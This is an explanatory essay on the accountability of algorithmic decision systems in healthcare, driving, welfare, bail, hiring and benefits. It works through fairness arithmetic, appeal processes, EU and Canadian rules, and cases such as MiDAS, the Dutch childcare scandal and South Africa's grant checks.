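
The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Detecting more cancers isn't always a benefit, because screening finds some slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, and treating them does no good. If the AI had found only more of these, one would not expect fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that AI can save work and find more cancers, and weaker evidence that it prevents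 dangerous ones from being missed.

These results justify the authority the AI had in the trial, which was to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. They don't justify letting it clear a woman with no radiologist involved, because the trial didn't test that. A health service that wanted to go further would need another trial, which could start with the mammograms the AI rates as least risky.

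The trial avoided two of the problems in Wisconsin. It compared whole ways of working, so the results include how radiologists responded to the AI. There are also established follow-up tests and treatments after a suspicious mammogram, whereas a Wisconsin school had to work out for itself what to do with a high-risk label.

### Waymo's average and California's freeways

Waymo's driverless cars have far more authority than the AI in the Swedish trial, because nobody in the car approves each turn. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

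On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

The crash record and the ban are compatible, because an average can hide poor performance in unusual conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the miles were on freeways and the rest on city streets, and that human drivers crash equally often per mile on both. If the cars had 50% more injury crashes than humans on freeways and 89% fewer on city streets, the overall reduction would still be about 82%. The reported incidents don't show that Waymo's freeway record is this bad, but the overall figure can't rule it out. A regulator would therefore need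 separate figures for freeways, and ideally for construction zones.

A count of injury crashes also leaves out near misses. A car that enters a closed lane when no workers are there adds nothing to the count, although the same mistake an hour later could kill someone. The record is too short to compare death rates reliably. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might have had three or four deaths over the same distance. With so few expected, even a large difference could be due to chance.

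If the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, restricting them means some passengers will now travel with a more dangerous driver. California limited this risk by withdrawing authority only for the kind of road where the cars had gone wrong. They stayed on city streets, where they were still giving more than half a million rides a week in mid-November. Waymo could make a good case for regaining the withdrawn authority by showing that the cars now recognise a closed road and obey the police. Another 100 million miles of ordinary city driving would not prove this.

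## Does the system's influence fall more heavily on some groups?

An average can hide differences between groups of people as well as between kinds of road. A system can affect one group more than another because it covers more of that group's members, because it makes more mistakes about them, or because people are less willing to override it in their cases.

A system can affect one group more than others simply because it is used on that group more often. In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to the child-welfare office involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Even if the county's risk score were equally accurate for everyone, its mistakes would fall disproportionately on Black families, because the county scores them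 at a much higher rate.

Unequal errors often start with the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s from its past admissions. The program copied the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. The choice of what to predict can also disadvantage some groups. If an employer defines a good worker as one who is rarely late, the model may give lower scores to people who live far from the office, who may be poorer and more often immigrants.

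### Direct and indirect discrimination

In European law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

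Removing ethnicity from the fraud score's inputs would eliminate the most obvious form of direct discrimination, but it would not prevent indirect discrimination, because a postcode or a history of casual work can stand in for ethnicity. Caseworkers can also discriminate directly even when ethnicity is not an input, for instance by giving only claimants of their own ethnicity the benefit of the doubt.

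Some unfairness falls outside both categories. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a model can group people in a way that matches no protected characteristic. If the fraud score penalised everyone who had changed phone number twice in a year, discrimination law might not protect them.

### Why a score can't be fair by every measure

Suppose the benefits office's 1,000 claimants belong to two groups of 500, A and B, and the score flags 50 people in each. Investigators find that 40 of the 50 people flagged in each group had been overpaid. Random checks of the other files suggest that the score missed 50 overpaid people in group A and 10 in group B.

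| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group the office overpays | 90 of 500 (18%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False positive rate: share of correctly paid people flagged | 10 of 410 (2.4%) | 10 of 450 (2.2%) |
| False negative rate: share of overpaid people missed | 50 of 90 (56%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

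The score treats the groups equally in terms of precision, since a flagged person is equally likely to have been overpaid in either group. But its false negative rate is lower for group B, so an overpaid person in that group is much more likely to be caught.

The vendor could try to equalise the false negative rates as well. Suppose a better score missed only 20% of overpaid people in each group, and 80% of its flags were still right. In group A it would make 72 correct flags and 18 wrong ones, so it would flag 4.4% of correctly paid people. In group B that figure would stay at 2.2%, so a correctly paid person in group A would be twice as likely to be flagged.

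This is a matter of arithmetic. If b is the base rate, then:

false positive rate = (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate) × b ÷ (1 − b)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no wrong flags or catches nobody. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved results of this kind in 2016. An office therefore has to decide which errors matter most. When a wrong flag can leave someone unable to pay rent, there is a good case for prioritizing the false positive rate.

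The base rates may be unreliable. If the office had checked group A's files more closely for years, it would have found more overpayments there even if both groups had the same true rate. Random checks of both groups reduce this problem.

### Four overrides and one

The caseworkers override 4 recommendations in group A and 1 in group B. If all five overrides are correct, group A has 46 suspensions, 6 of them wrong, and group B has 49, 9 of them wrong. The score wrongly flagged ten people in each group, so an audit of the score alone would miss this difference, which comes from the caseworkers' review.

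These figures don't justify accusing the caseworkers of bias. If they overrode five of the 100 flags at random, the split between the groups would be at least as uneven as 4 to 1 about 36% of the time. If the same pattern continued for a year, the totals would be 48 overrides in group A and 12 in group B, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

Even then, the office would not know the reason. Claimants in group A might have sent in more documents, or one generous caseworker might have handled most of their files. To tell these explanations apart, the office would need to compare how often each caseworker overrides wrong flags in each group.

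### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants' risk since 1976. By 2011 the formula used twelve questions, about matters such as past convictions and missed court dates, and judges were told only whether the result was low, moderate or high (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but before the law judges had been waiving money bail for only 32% of them.

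*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) measured the recommendation's effect by comparing defendants who received it with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. The recommendation raised the share of decisions without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Although its formal status was the same for both groups, it had almost twice as much influence in white defendants' cases.

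Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges ignoring the recommendation when the defendant was Black. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less in general. If a judge in a mostly white county followed it for everyone and a judge in a mixed county ignored it for everyone, white defendants across the state would still gain more.

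It is less clear why judges responded differently to the recommendation. Kentucky's judges are elected, and the recommendation let them share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may have felt less protected by the recommendation. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether the county is rural, so something else about cities could explain the link.

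The racial result is also less secure than the main one, since the results in a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), no longer cover race. The revision lowers the estimated effect for borderline cases from a 50% increase in lenient decisions to 30–40%, because the law also required judges to consider risk levels that some had been ignoring. The effect may not have lasted. The Intercept (2020) reported research by Megan Stevenson showing that more than half of the law's initial impact had disappeared by early 2016.

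### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, human discretion seems to have reduced racial disparity instead. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared screeners' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20. It reported that the racial gap in investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points under the score alone but was 9 with screeners deciding.

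The county then gave the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in an *Extended Analysis* of that paper. The score alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Workers using the score investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Part of the narrowing comes from workers investigating fewer children of both races, but the gap also shrank in relative terms. Black children were 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the score alone and 16% more likely when workers decided.

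Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 staff to find out how this happened. Nine of them thought the score was too high for families with long records in public systems and too low for families who, for example, paid for private therapy. Because Black families in the county have more such records on average, workers who corrected for this narrowed the racial gap, even when they were not thinking about race. One worker wanted to dismiss a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

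Five caseworkers also took into account bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing the case of a white boy who needed nine root canals, and believed his dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Workers discussed uncertain cases with each other, which may have limited the effect of individual prejudices.

It is unclear whether the narrower gap came with any loss of accuracy. In the original paper, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. Accuracy is also hard to judge because the measure counts a child's later removal from home as proof that an investigation was right, and removal is much more likely once an investigation has begun.

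### When discretion narrows a gap

The comparison between Kentucky and Allegheny looks different when it includes decisions from before each change. The Kentucky figures show how much more often white defendants avoided money bail, and the Allegheny figures show how much more often Black children were investigated.

| Who decides | Kentucky gap | Allegheny gap |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the change | 1.4 points | 7.8 points |
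| The recommendation or score alone | 3.3 points | 17.9 points |
| People, after the change | 9.3 points | 7.1 points |

In Kentucky, the judges and the recommendation together produced a wider gap between groups than either did alone. In Allegheny, the workers kept most of the score's gap out of their decisions, but the gap that remained was close to what it had been before they had the score. Cheng and colleagues' findings therefore don't show that introducing the score greatly reduced inequality.

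Rittenhouse and colleagues find a larger improvement. Using records from 2010 to 2020, they estimate that introducing the tool cut an 11-point gap in investigations by 3.3 points, mainly among high-risk cases, where the software recommends investigation by default. They dismiss the score-only policy as theoretical, since the county never meant decisions to rest on the score alone. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

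Discretion probably helped in Allegheny because the workers had relevant information that the score left out, including how its records came to be uneven. In Kentucky, the recommendation applied one cut-off to everyone, but whether a defendant benefited depended heavily on which judge heard the case, a factor unrelated to the defendant's risk. An office can check what its own overrides depend on. They may correct the score's errors if they reflect facts about the claimant that it omits. If they depend mainly on who opens the file, they add chance to the decisions, and one group may fare worse.

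Combining human judgment with a score can also reduce the disparities that each would produce alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American child-protection agency. With the score, workers investigated fewer low-risk Black children, whom they had investigated at unusually high rates. The paper's simulations suggest that the score alone would have subjected more Hispanic and low-income children to investigation than workers did. Hospital admissions for injuries also fell by 21%, so the fairer pattern does not seem to have put children in danger. But only 4% of the children were Black, so the finding about them is tentative.

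### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud between about 2005 and 2019. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Two parents could therefore get different scores only because one was not Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. According to Amnesty International, the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications did not know why the model had selected each one, so they had little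 chance of noticing or correcting the bias.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Officials also investigated entire childcare agencies and stopped payments to all their clients, sometimes after singling out people of a particular nationality. The "all or nothing" reading of the law then left parents with ruinous debts over small gaps in paperwork. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the parents it still selected would have faced the same demands.

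### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and past benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. The city spent roughly €500,000 on the project and consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the plan.

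The first version left out nationality, but in tests it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which largely removed the difference on historical files.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications with real problems. The city abandoned it that November.

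The reversal shows why a fairness test on old files is not enough. New applicants can differ from past ones, and a correction that balances errors in one set of people may unbalance them in another. Some of the reversal may also have been chance, since a pilot of this size produces few wrong flags for each group. The city's best decision was to run a trial whose results could stop the project. There is little reason to let a model influence decisions if it performs no better than caseworkers, even if its errors fall equally on everyone.

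### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. But American employment discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case continue on that basis. She reasoned that, if Mobley's account is true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She added that Workday's part was not less significant just because software did the work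 instead of a person. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

The ruling is based on what the software does rather than what the contract calls it. This matters for applicants because a person turned down by 100 employers could hardly investigate and sue each one. The ruling also gives the vendor a reason to test its tools for unequal effects, which a single employer with a few dozen applicants could not do reliably.

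In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide who were 40 or over and had applied since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be enormous. In July 2025 she extended the group to include people whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a set of AI tools that Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminate.

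## Can the people affected challenge the system's part in a decision?

Derek Mobley describes getting a job rejection at 1:50 in the morning, which suggests that software made the decision. Most people get no such clue. Someone who doesn't know that a system played a part in a decision can't challenge that part, however good the appeal process is.

### The steps of a challenge

The table lists the six steps of a full challenge, what a claimant at the benefits office needs at each one, and how each could fail.

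| Step | What the claimant needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn of the suspension and of the score's part in it | The letter says only that a caseworker decided |
| Reasons | To learn what counted against her | The letter mentions "irregularities" |
| Putting her case | To submit her own evidence | The appeal form doesn't accept documents |
| Review | A person who can reach a different decision | The reviewer runs the same score again |
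| Remedy | Her payments back, soon enough to help | The money arrives after the eviction |
| Correction for others | A fix for the fault that caught her | The office repays her and changes nothing else |

Failure at any step can make the others useless. A reviewer with full power to restore a payment can't help a claimant who never saw the letter. Steps that each look fairly successful can also fail most claimants when combined. If each of the first five steps stops one in five of the wrongly suspended claimants who reach it, only about a third get a remedy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

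Correcting the same error for other people is the easiest step to leave out, because a claimant who has won her money back has little reason to keep fighting. Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which sets out the safeguards for solely automated decisions, doesn't require the organisation to look for others with the same problem. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won individual cases for years while the department kept sending demands.

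### What people expect of a right to contest

In 2019 the Australian government consulted the public on eight voluntary principles for AI, including contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed challenges, appeals or redress. Most submitters expected the process to look like an appeal against a human decision, starting with a complaint to the organisation and ending with an ombudsman, tribunal or court. Several asked for a human reviewer, and one wanted this even where a person had already made the final decision.

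The submissions broadly agreed that people need to know about a decision, get an explanation and have a clear way to ask for a review. They said little about what the explanation should contain, and none described in detail how a person would ask for a review. They differed on what people should be able to challenge. Some would allow challenges to the system's design or training data, while others noted that one person could hardly bring such a challenge alone and suggested class actions.

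Lyons and colleagues doubt that the existing processes are enough, because the people who designed those processes had human errors in mind. It isn't obvious what a human reviewer of an automated decision should do. She could check the input data, examine how the program works, or decide the case afresh, and each requires different skills and information. An appeal process may also work poorly in practice. In a survey of social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, many of those who appealed a platform's decision got no instructions on how to do so, or no answer.

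Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, so they are better evidence of what the organizations likely to run an appeal process expect than of what someone who has lost a benefit needs.

Ji finds a similar gap in research on human oversight, which mostly focuses on whether the official using a system exercises good judgment. Ji argues that this leaves out whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and influence it. A caseworker might spend 24 minutes on a file and weigh everything in it without learning that the payslip is missing because the employer went bankrupt. Better oversight would have made her more careful without giving the claimant a say in the decision.

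Ji also sees a limit in research on "recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a better result. This research takes the goal and the criteria as fixed. A claimant might learn that a payslip would clear her flag, but get no chance to argue that a missing payslip is a poor sign of fraud. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a whole life, such as a career. The argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often people are left without a say.

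### How much explanation does EU law require?

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached that rating, and it withheld much of the answer as a trade secret.

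The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

The court also ruled that a company can't withhold the information simply by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person affected and decides how much to disclose to them. An Austrian law that normally ruled out access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

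If the same rule applied at the benefits office, a letter might read, "Your score was 71, and we review files that score 70 or more. You had no recent payslip on file, which added 12 points." A claimant who uploaded her payslip last week would see the mistake. But the letter would help much less if she wanted to prove that the score was unfair to people in casual work. Lyons and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations of what would have changed the result rarely provide enough to support a court case.

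The ruling also applies only if the decision is automated in the GDPR's sense. Since the SCHUFA judgment, that includes some scores that another organisation relies on heavily, but an office whose caseworkers review files properly may not have to give such an explanation. Where explaining every decision is impractical, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* suggests publishing what the system is meant to do and sending short, plain-language letters when the consequences are serious.

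### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect fraud. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, such as a difference between what a worker and an employer had reported, it sent the worker a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The worker had ten days to answer. If the worker didn't answer, or if the program treated the answer as an admission, it could make a finding of fraud without any human involvement.

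The challenge process failed from the start. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. The notices barely explained what the person was accused of. People had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the accusation only after the deadline, when the state took their wages or tax refunds. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

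The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made up to August 2015, partly because of a federal lawsuit.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 wrong findings. Some of the people who received them had still been overpaid, since an honest mistake can also cause an overpayment. (The widely quoted 93% figure comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the automatic cases.) Having a person involved was a weak safeguard, since nearly half of the findings with human involvement were wrong too. Their lower error rate doesn't prove that staff caught the program's mistakes, because the cases that reached staff may have been different.

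The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for denying them due process, and the state settled for another $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS began. By then some people had gone bankrupt. Ji argues that institutions should try to restore the opportunities people lose when a system fails them, which a refund alone does not do.

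### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults of working age with little or no income. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). Each month the social security agency, SASSA, checks people's details against government databases and asks banks whether each person's accounts have received more than R624.

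May (2026) reports in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that Buhle Sibya lost the grant in January 2023 because the bank check found additional income. Sibya testified that the only such money was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. A SASSA manager told May that in the early days the agency passed complaints to the bank's IT staff, who checked whether the program had made a mistake. A check like that can find a wrong total, but not the error in Sibya's case, where the program added up the deposits correctly but counted a funeral contribution as income.

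The High Court's judgment, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), quotes a regulation that barred people from submitting evidence on appeal that they had not given when they applied. Someone refused because of an outdated employment record therefore couldn't send the tribunal new proof that the job had ended. People also had to appeal online.

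Very few appeals succeeded. The Citizen, a South African newspaper, reported in 2024 that the government had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals. At a hearing in August 2026, the lawyer for the organisations challenging the system said that people now lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The lawyer also said that up to 33% of applicants may be wrongly excluded. This figure is one party's claim rather than a court's finding. The failed appeals neither confirm nor refute it, because a tribunal that won't look at new evidence will reject good cases as well as bad ones.

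In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala struck down the database and bank checks, the online-only applications and the ban on new evidence. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala also held that income means money received regularly from work, business or investments, so Sibya's R1,000 would not count. The judgment found that the checks were inaccurate and that the government kept using them to hold down the number of people it had to pay.

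That conclusion rests partly on a fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules took effect in April 2022. But those rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks can't account for the whole fall. The remedy was also unreliable. Both sides accepted that 10% to 15% of successful applicants went unpaid each month.

None of this has changed the system yet. The government's appeal suspended Twala's order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled when Damons reported on 25 November. Meanwhile, SASSA has contracts with six banks to run checks every six months on people who receive other grants, including grants for children and older people. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that sued, objects in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury used conditions on SASSA's budget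 to bring about these checks.

The government's main practical defence is that about 15 million people are on the system and processing them by hand would cause "administrative paralysis", as its lawyer told the court (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The lawyer accepted that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and correct it.

A rough calculation supports only part of this defence. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 15 million cases every month, SASSA would need nearly 17,000 full-time staff, each working 150 hours a month. Reviewing a million appeals at the same rate would take about 1,100. That is still a lot of people, but far fewer, and the number of appeals would probably fall if the databases were more accurate. A government that defends automated checks by pointing to appeals has a particular reason to make sure that appeals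 can find the checks' mistakes.

### Ten appeals and eight reversals

The outcomes of appeals don't show how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 95 people whose payments the benefits office suspended this month appeal, and the office reverses 8 of the suspensions. The director might say that only 8 of the 95 suspensions, or 8%, were wrong, which assumes that the office was right to suspend payments to all 85 people who did not appeal. A critic might say that about 76 of the 95 were probably wrong, which assumes that the 80% error rate among the appealed suspensions applies to the rest.

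If the office never reverses a correct suspension, then:

wrong suspensions = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly suspended people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

The office knows only the number of reversals. Each row of the table would produce the same record of 10 appeals and 8 reversals.

| Wrongly suspended people who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrong suspensions | Wrongly suspended people who never appealed |
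|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 53% | 100% | 15 | 7 |
| 25% | 80% | 40 | 30 |
| 10% | 100% | 80 | 72 |

The row with 15 wrong suspensions matches the earlier example, in which 80 of the 95 claimants had been overpaid. The critic's estimate is far too high in that case, because people who know they are entitled to the money are more likely to appeal. But the other rows are also possible, because someone who is ill, reads poorly or has just lost her phone along with her income may not appeal even with strong grounds.

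The eight reversals show that at least eight suspensions were wrong and that the caseworkers' first review missed the errors. The other 85 people did not necessarily accept the decision.

Appeal rates are a poor measure of error for the same reason. In 2024 an official in charge of South Africa's grant appeals told The Citizen that most appellants now realised an appeal might not help. If people stop appealing because they expect to lose, the appeal rate falls without the system making fewer mistakes. An office's appeal rate may also double because it writes clearer letters and accepts appeals by phone, even though it is treating claimants better.

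To learn about the 85, the office has to look at some of their files. It could pick 20 at random each month and give them to a caseworker who hasn't seen the score. At 24 minutes a file, the review would take her about eight hours. If 7 of the 85 suspensions were wrong, she would find one or two a month, or about 20 a year. She would also need to phone the claimants, because the missing explanation may not be in the file.

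### Does more influence call for stronger rights?

The more a system influences a decision, the stronger a person's right to challenge the system's part in it should probably be. If the score changes only 2 of the 95 suspensions, a claimant who persuades the caseworker has usually addressed the real basis for the decision. If it changes 35, she may also need to challenge the data behind the score or the weight it gives to a missing payslip.

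In one of the Australian submissions, a policy centre at the University of Queensland asked why it should matter whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. It said that the basis for the decision and the ability to appeal are what matter. This is right about whether someone should have an appeal. A claimant whose payment stops because a caseworker misread her payslip is in as much trouble as one whom an automated score wrongly flagged. The system's influence matters more for what the appeal must be able to examine. A reviewer who can't see the score's inputs can correct the caseworker's mistake but not an error in the score.

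Stronger rights also have drawbacks, starting with delay. Suppose the office can review 20 appeals a month and decides to keep paying anyone who appeals. This gives the 80 overpaid claimants a reason to appeal too. If all 95 claimants do, the backlog grows by 75 a month, and each extra week of payments to the overpaid group costs $16,000. If the office doesn't pay people while they wait, the queue leaves entitled claimants without income for longer. Checking documents within two weeks, and continuing payments until then, would limit both problems.

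Fuller explanations could also help people cheat, although telling a claimant that she needs a payslip does little harm if the office checks payslips with employers. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or court can examine more sensitive information before any of it is disclosed.

Unequal ability to appeal is harder to fix, because a right to appeal helps most the people who know how to use it. If the office spends its extra staff time on longer hearings, claimants with an adviser or a confident relative will probably gain most. If it then adjusts the score to avoid the errors found through appeals, the score will improve for those same people, but errors affecting people who don't appeal will remain. If the office instead phoned all 95 claimants for ten minutes each before stopping their payments, the calls would take about 16 hours a month and reach many people who would never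 fill in a form. Advisers and organisations should also be able to bring a case on behalf of a group, as they did in South Africa.

The office can reduce the burden further by using each successful appeal to look for similar mistakes in other cases. Suppose five of the eight reversals happened because the program couldn't read payslips photographed on a phone. The office could then search the other 85 files, and those from earlier months, for photographed payslips and restore any payment it had stopped for the same reason. Those claimants would get their money back without having to appeal or even know that the score was wrong.

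## How do governments tie safeguards to what is at stake?

Searching old files for misread payslips repairs mistakes only after they have cost someone money, but governments can also require safeguards before a system goes into use. Requiring every safeguard for a program that sorts documents by date would be wasteful, so some governments require more when a wrong decision would do more harm. Canada is unusually explicit about this. It uses a questionnaire to score each system and lists the duties that apply to each range of scores.

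### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to most federal departments. It covers technology that "either assists or replaces" an official's judgment, so a department can't avoid the directive by calling a score advisory. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives launching an investigation into someone's conduct as one example of an administrative decision. At the benefits office, the directive would arguably cover the fraud score both when it selects files to open and when it recommends suspensions.

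Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score. Mitigation points reduce it only if the department earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points:

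current score = raw impact score × 0.85, if the mitigation score is 62 or more

current score = raw impact score, if the mitigation score is 61 or less

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The duties in this table come from its earlier consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

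| Level | Score | Notice | Explanation | Peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Plain-language notice | Published account of how the system works | None | The system may decide |
| II | 26–50% | Plain-language notice | Published account, plus personal reasons for a refusal | At least one expert | The system may decide |
| III | 51–75% | Notice with a pointer to the published account | Published account, plus personal reasons for a refusal | At least one expert | A human must decide |
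| IV | 76–100% | Notice with a pointer to the published account | Published account, plus personal reasons for a refusal | At least two experts | A human must decide |

The 2023 text had essentially the same rules on peer review and human decisions, but it required no notice at Level I. The higher levels also need more senior approval, from the department's top official at Level III and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV.

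### Scoring the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office is a Canadian federal body. The points it scores below are invented, but the maximums are the tool's own.

| Risk area | What raises the office's score | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | It serves people on low incomes, and fraudsters may try to exploit the system | 12 | 22 |
| System | A private vendor built and configured it | 9 | 17 |
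| Algorithm | It finds patterns in past suspensions | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Claimants can lose their income for weeks | 29 | 52 |
| Data | It combines personal data from several sources | 27 | 55 |
| Total | | 84 | 169 |

The office has 50 mitigation points, too few for a deduction, so its score is 84 ÷ 169, or 49.7%. This puts the system at Level II, where the directive would allow it to suspend payments without a caseworker.

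One question asks whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain. The office doesn't know, because the vendor hasn't told it. The instructions are to choose the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown, so the office has scored 0. Suppose "yes" is worth 3 points, which is plausible because an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* allowed 6 points in total for two questions about secrecy and explainability. If the vendor now admits it can't explain individual scores, the office's total rises to 87, or 51.5%. That moves the system to Level III, where a human must make every final decision.

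The system was just as hard to explain before the office found out, so the instruction about unknown answers rewards an office for not asking its vendor. Giving unknown answers the highest score would give offices a reason to ask.

Mitigation can return the office to a lower level. Suppose it improves its audit trail, consults claimants and reaches 62 mitigation points. Its score falls to 87 × 0.85, or about 74, which is 44% of the maximum. That puts it back at Level II, where a human no longer has to make the decision. A well-managed system may well deserve lighter rules, but an audit trail can't replace a caseworker who phones a claimant about a missing payslip.

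### A real benefits system at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts a backlog of Employment Insurance claims. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives, which has happened about 300,000 times a year since 2013 and more than 1.7 million times during the pandemic. The model predicts whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close the claims in the last group so that officers can concentrate on the rest.

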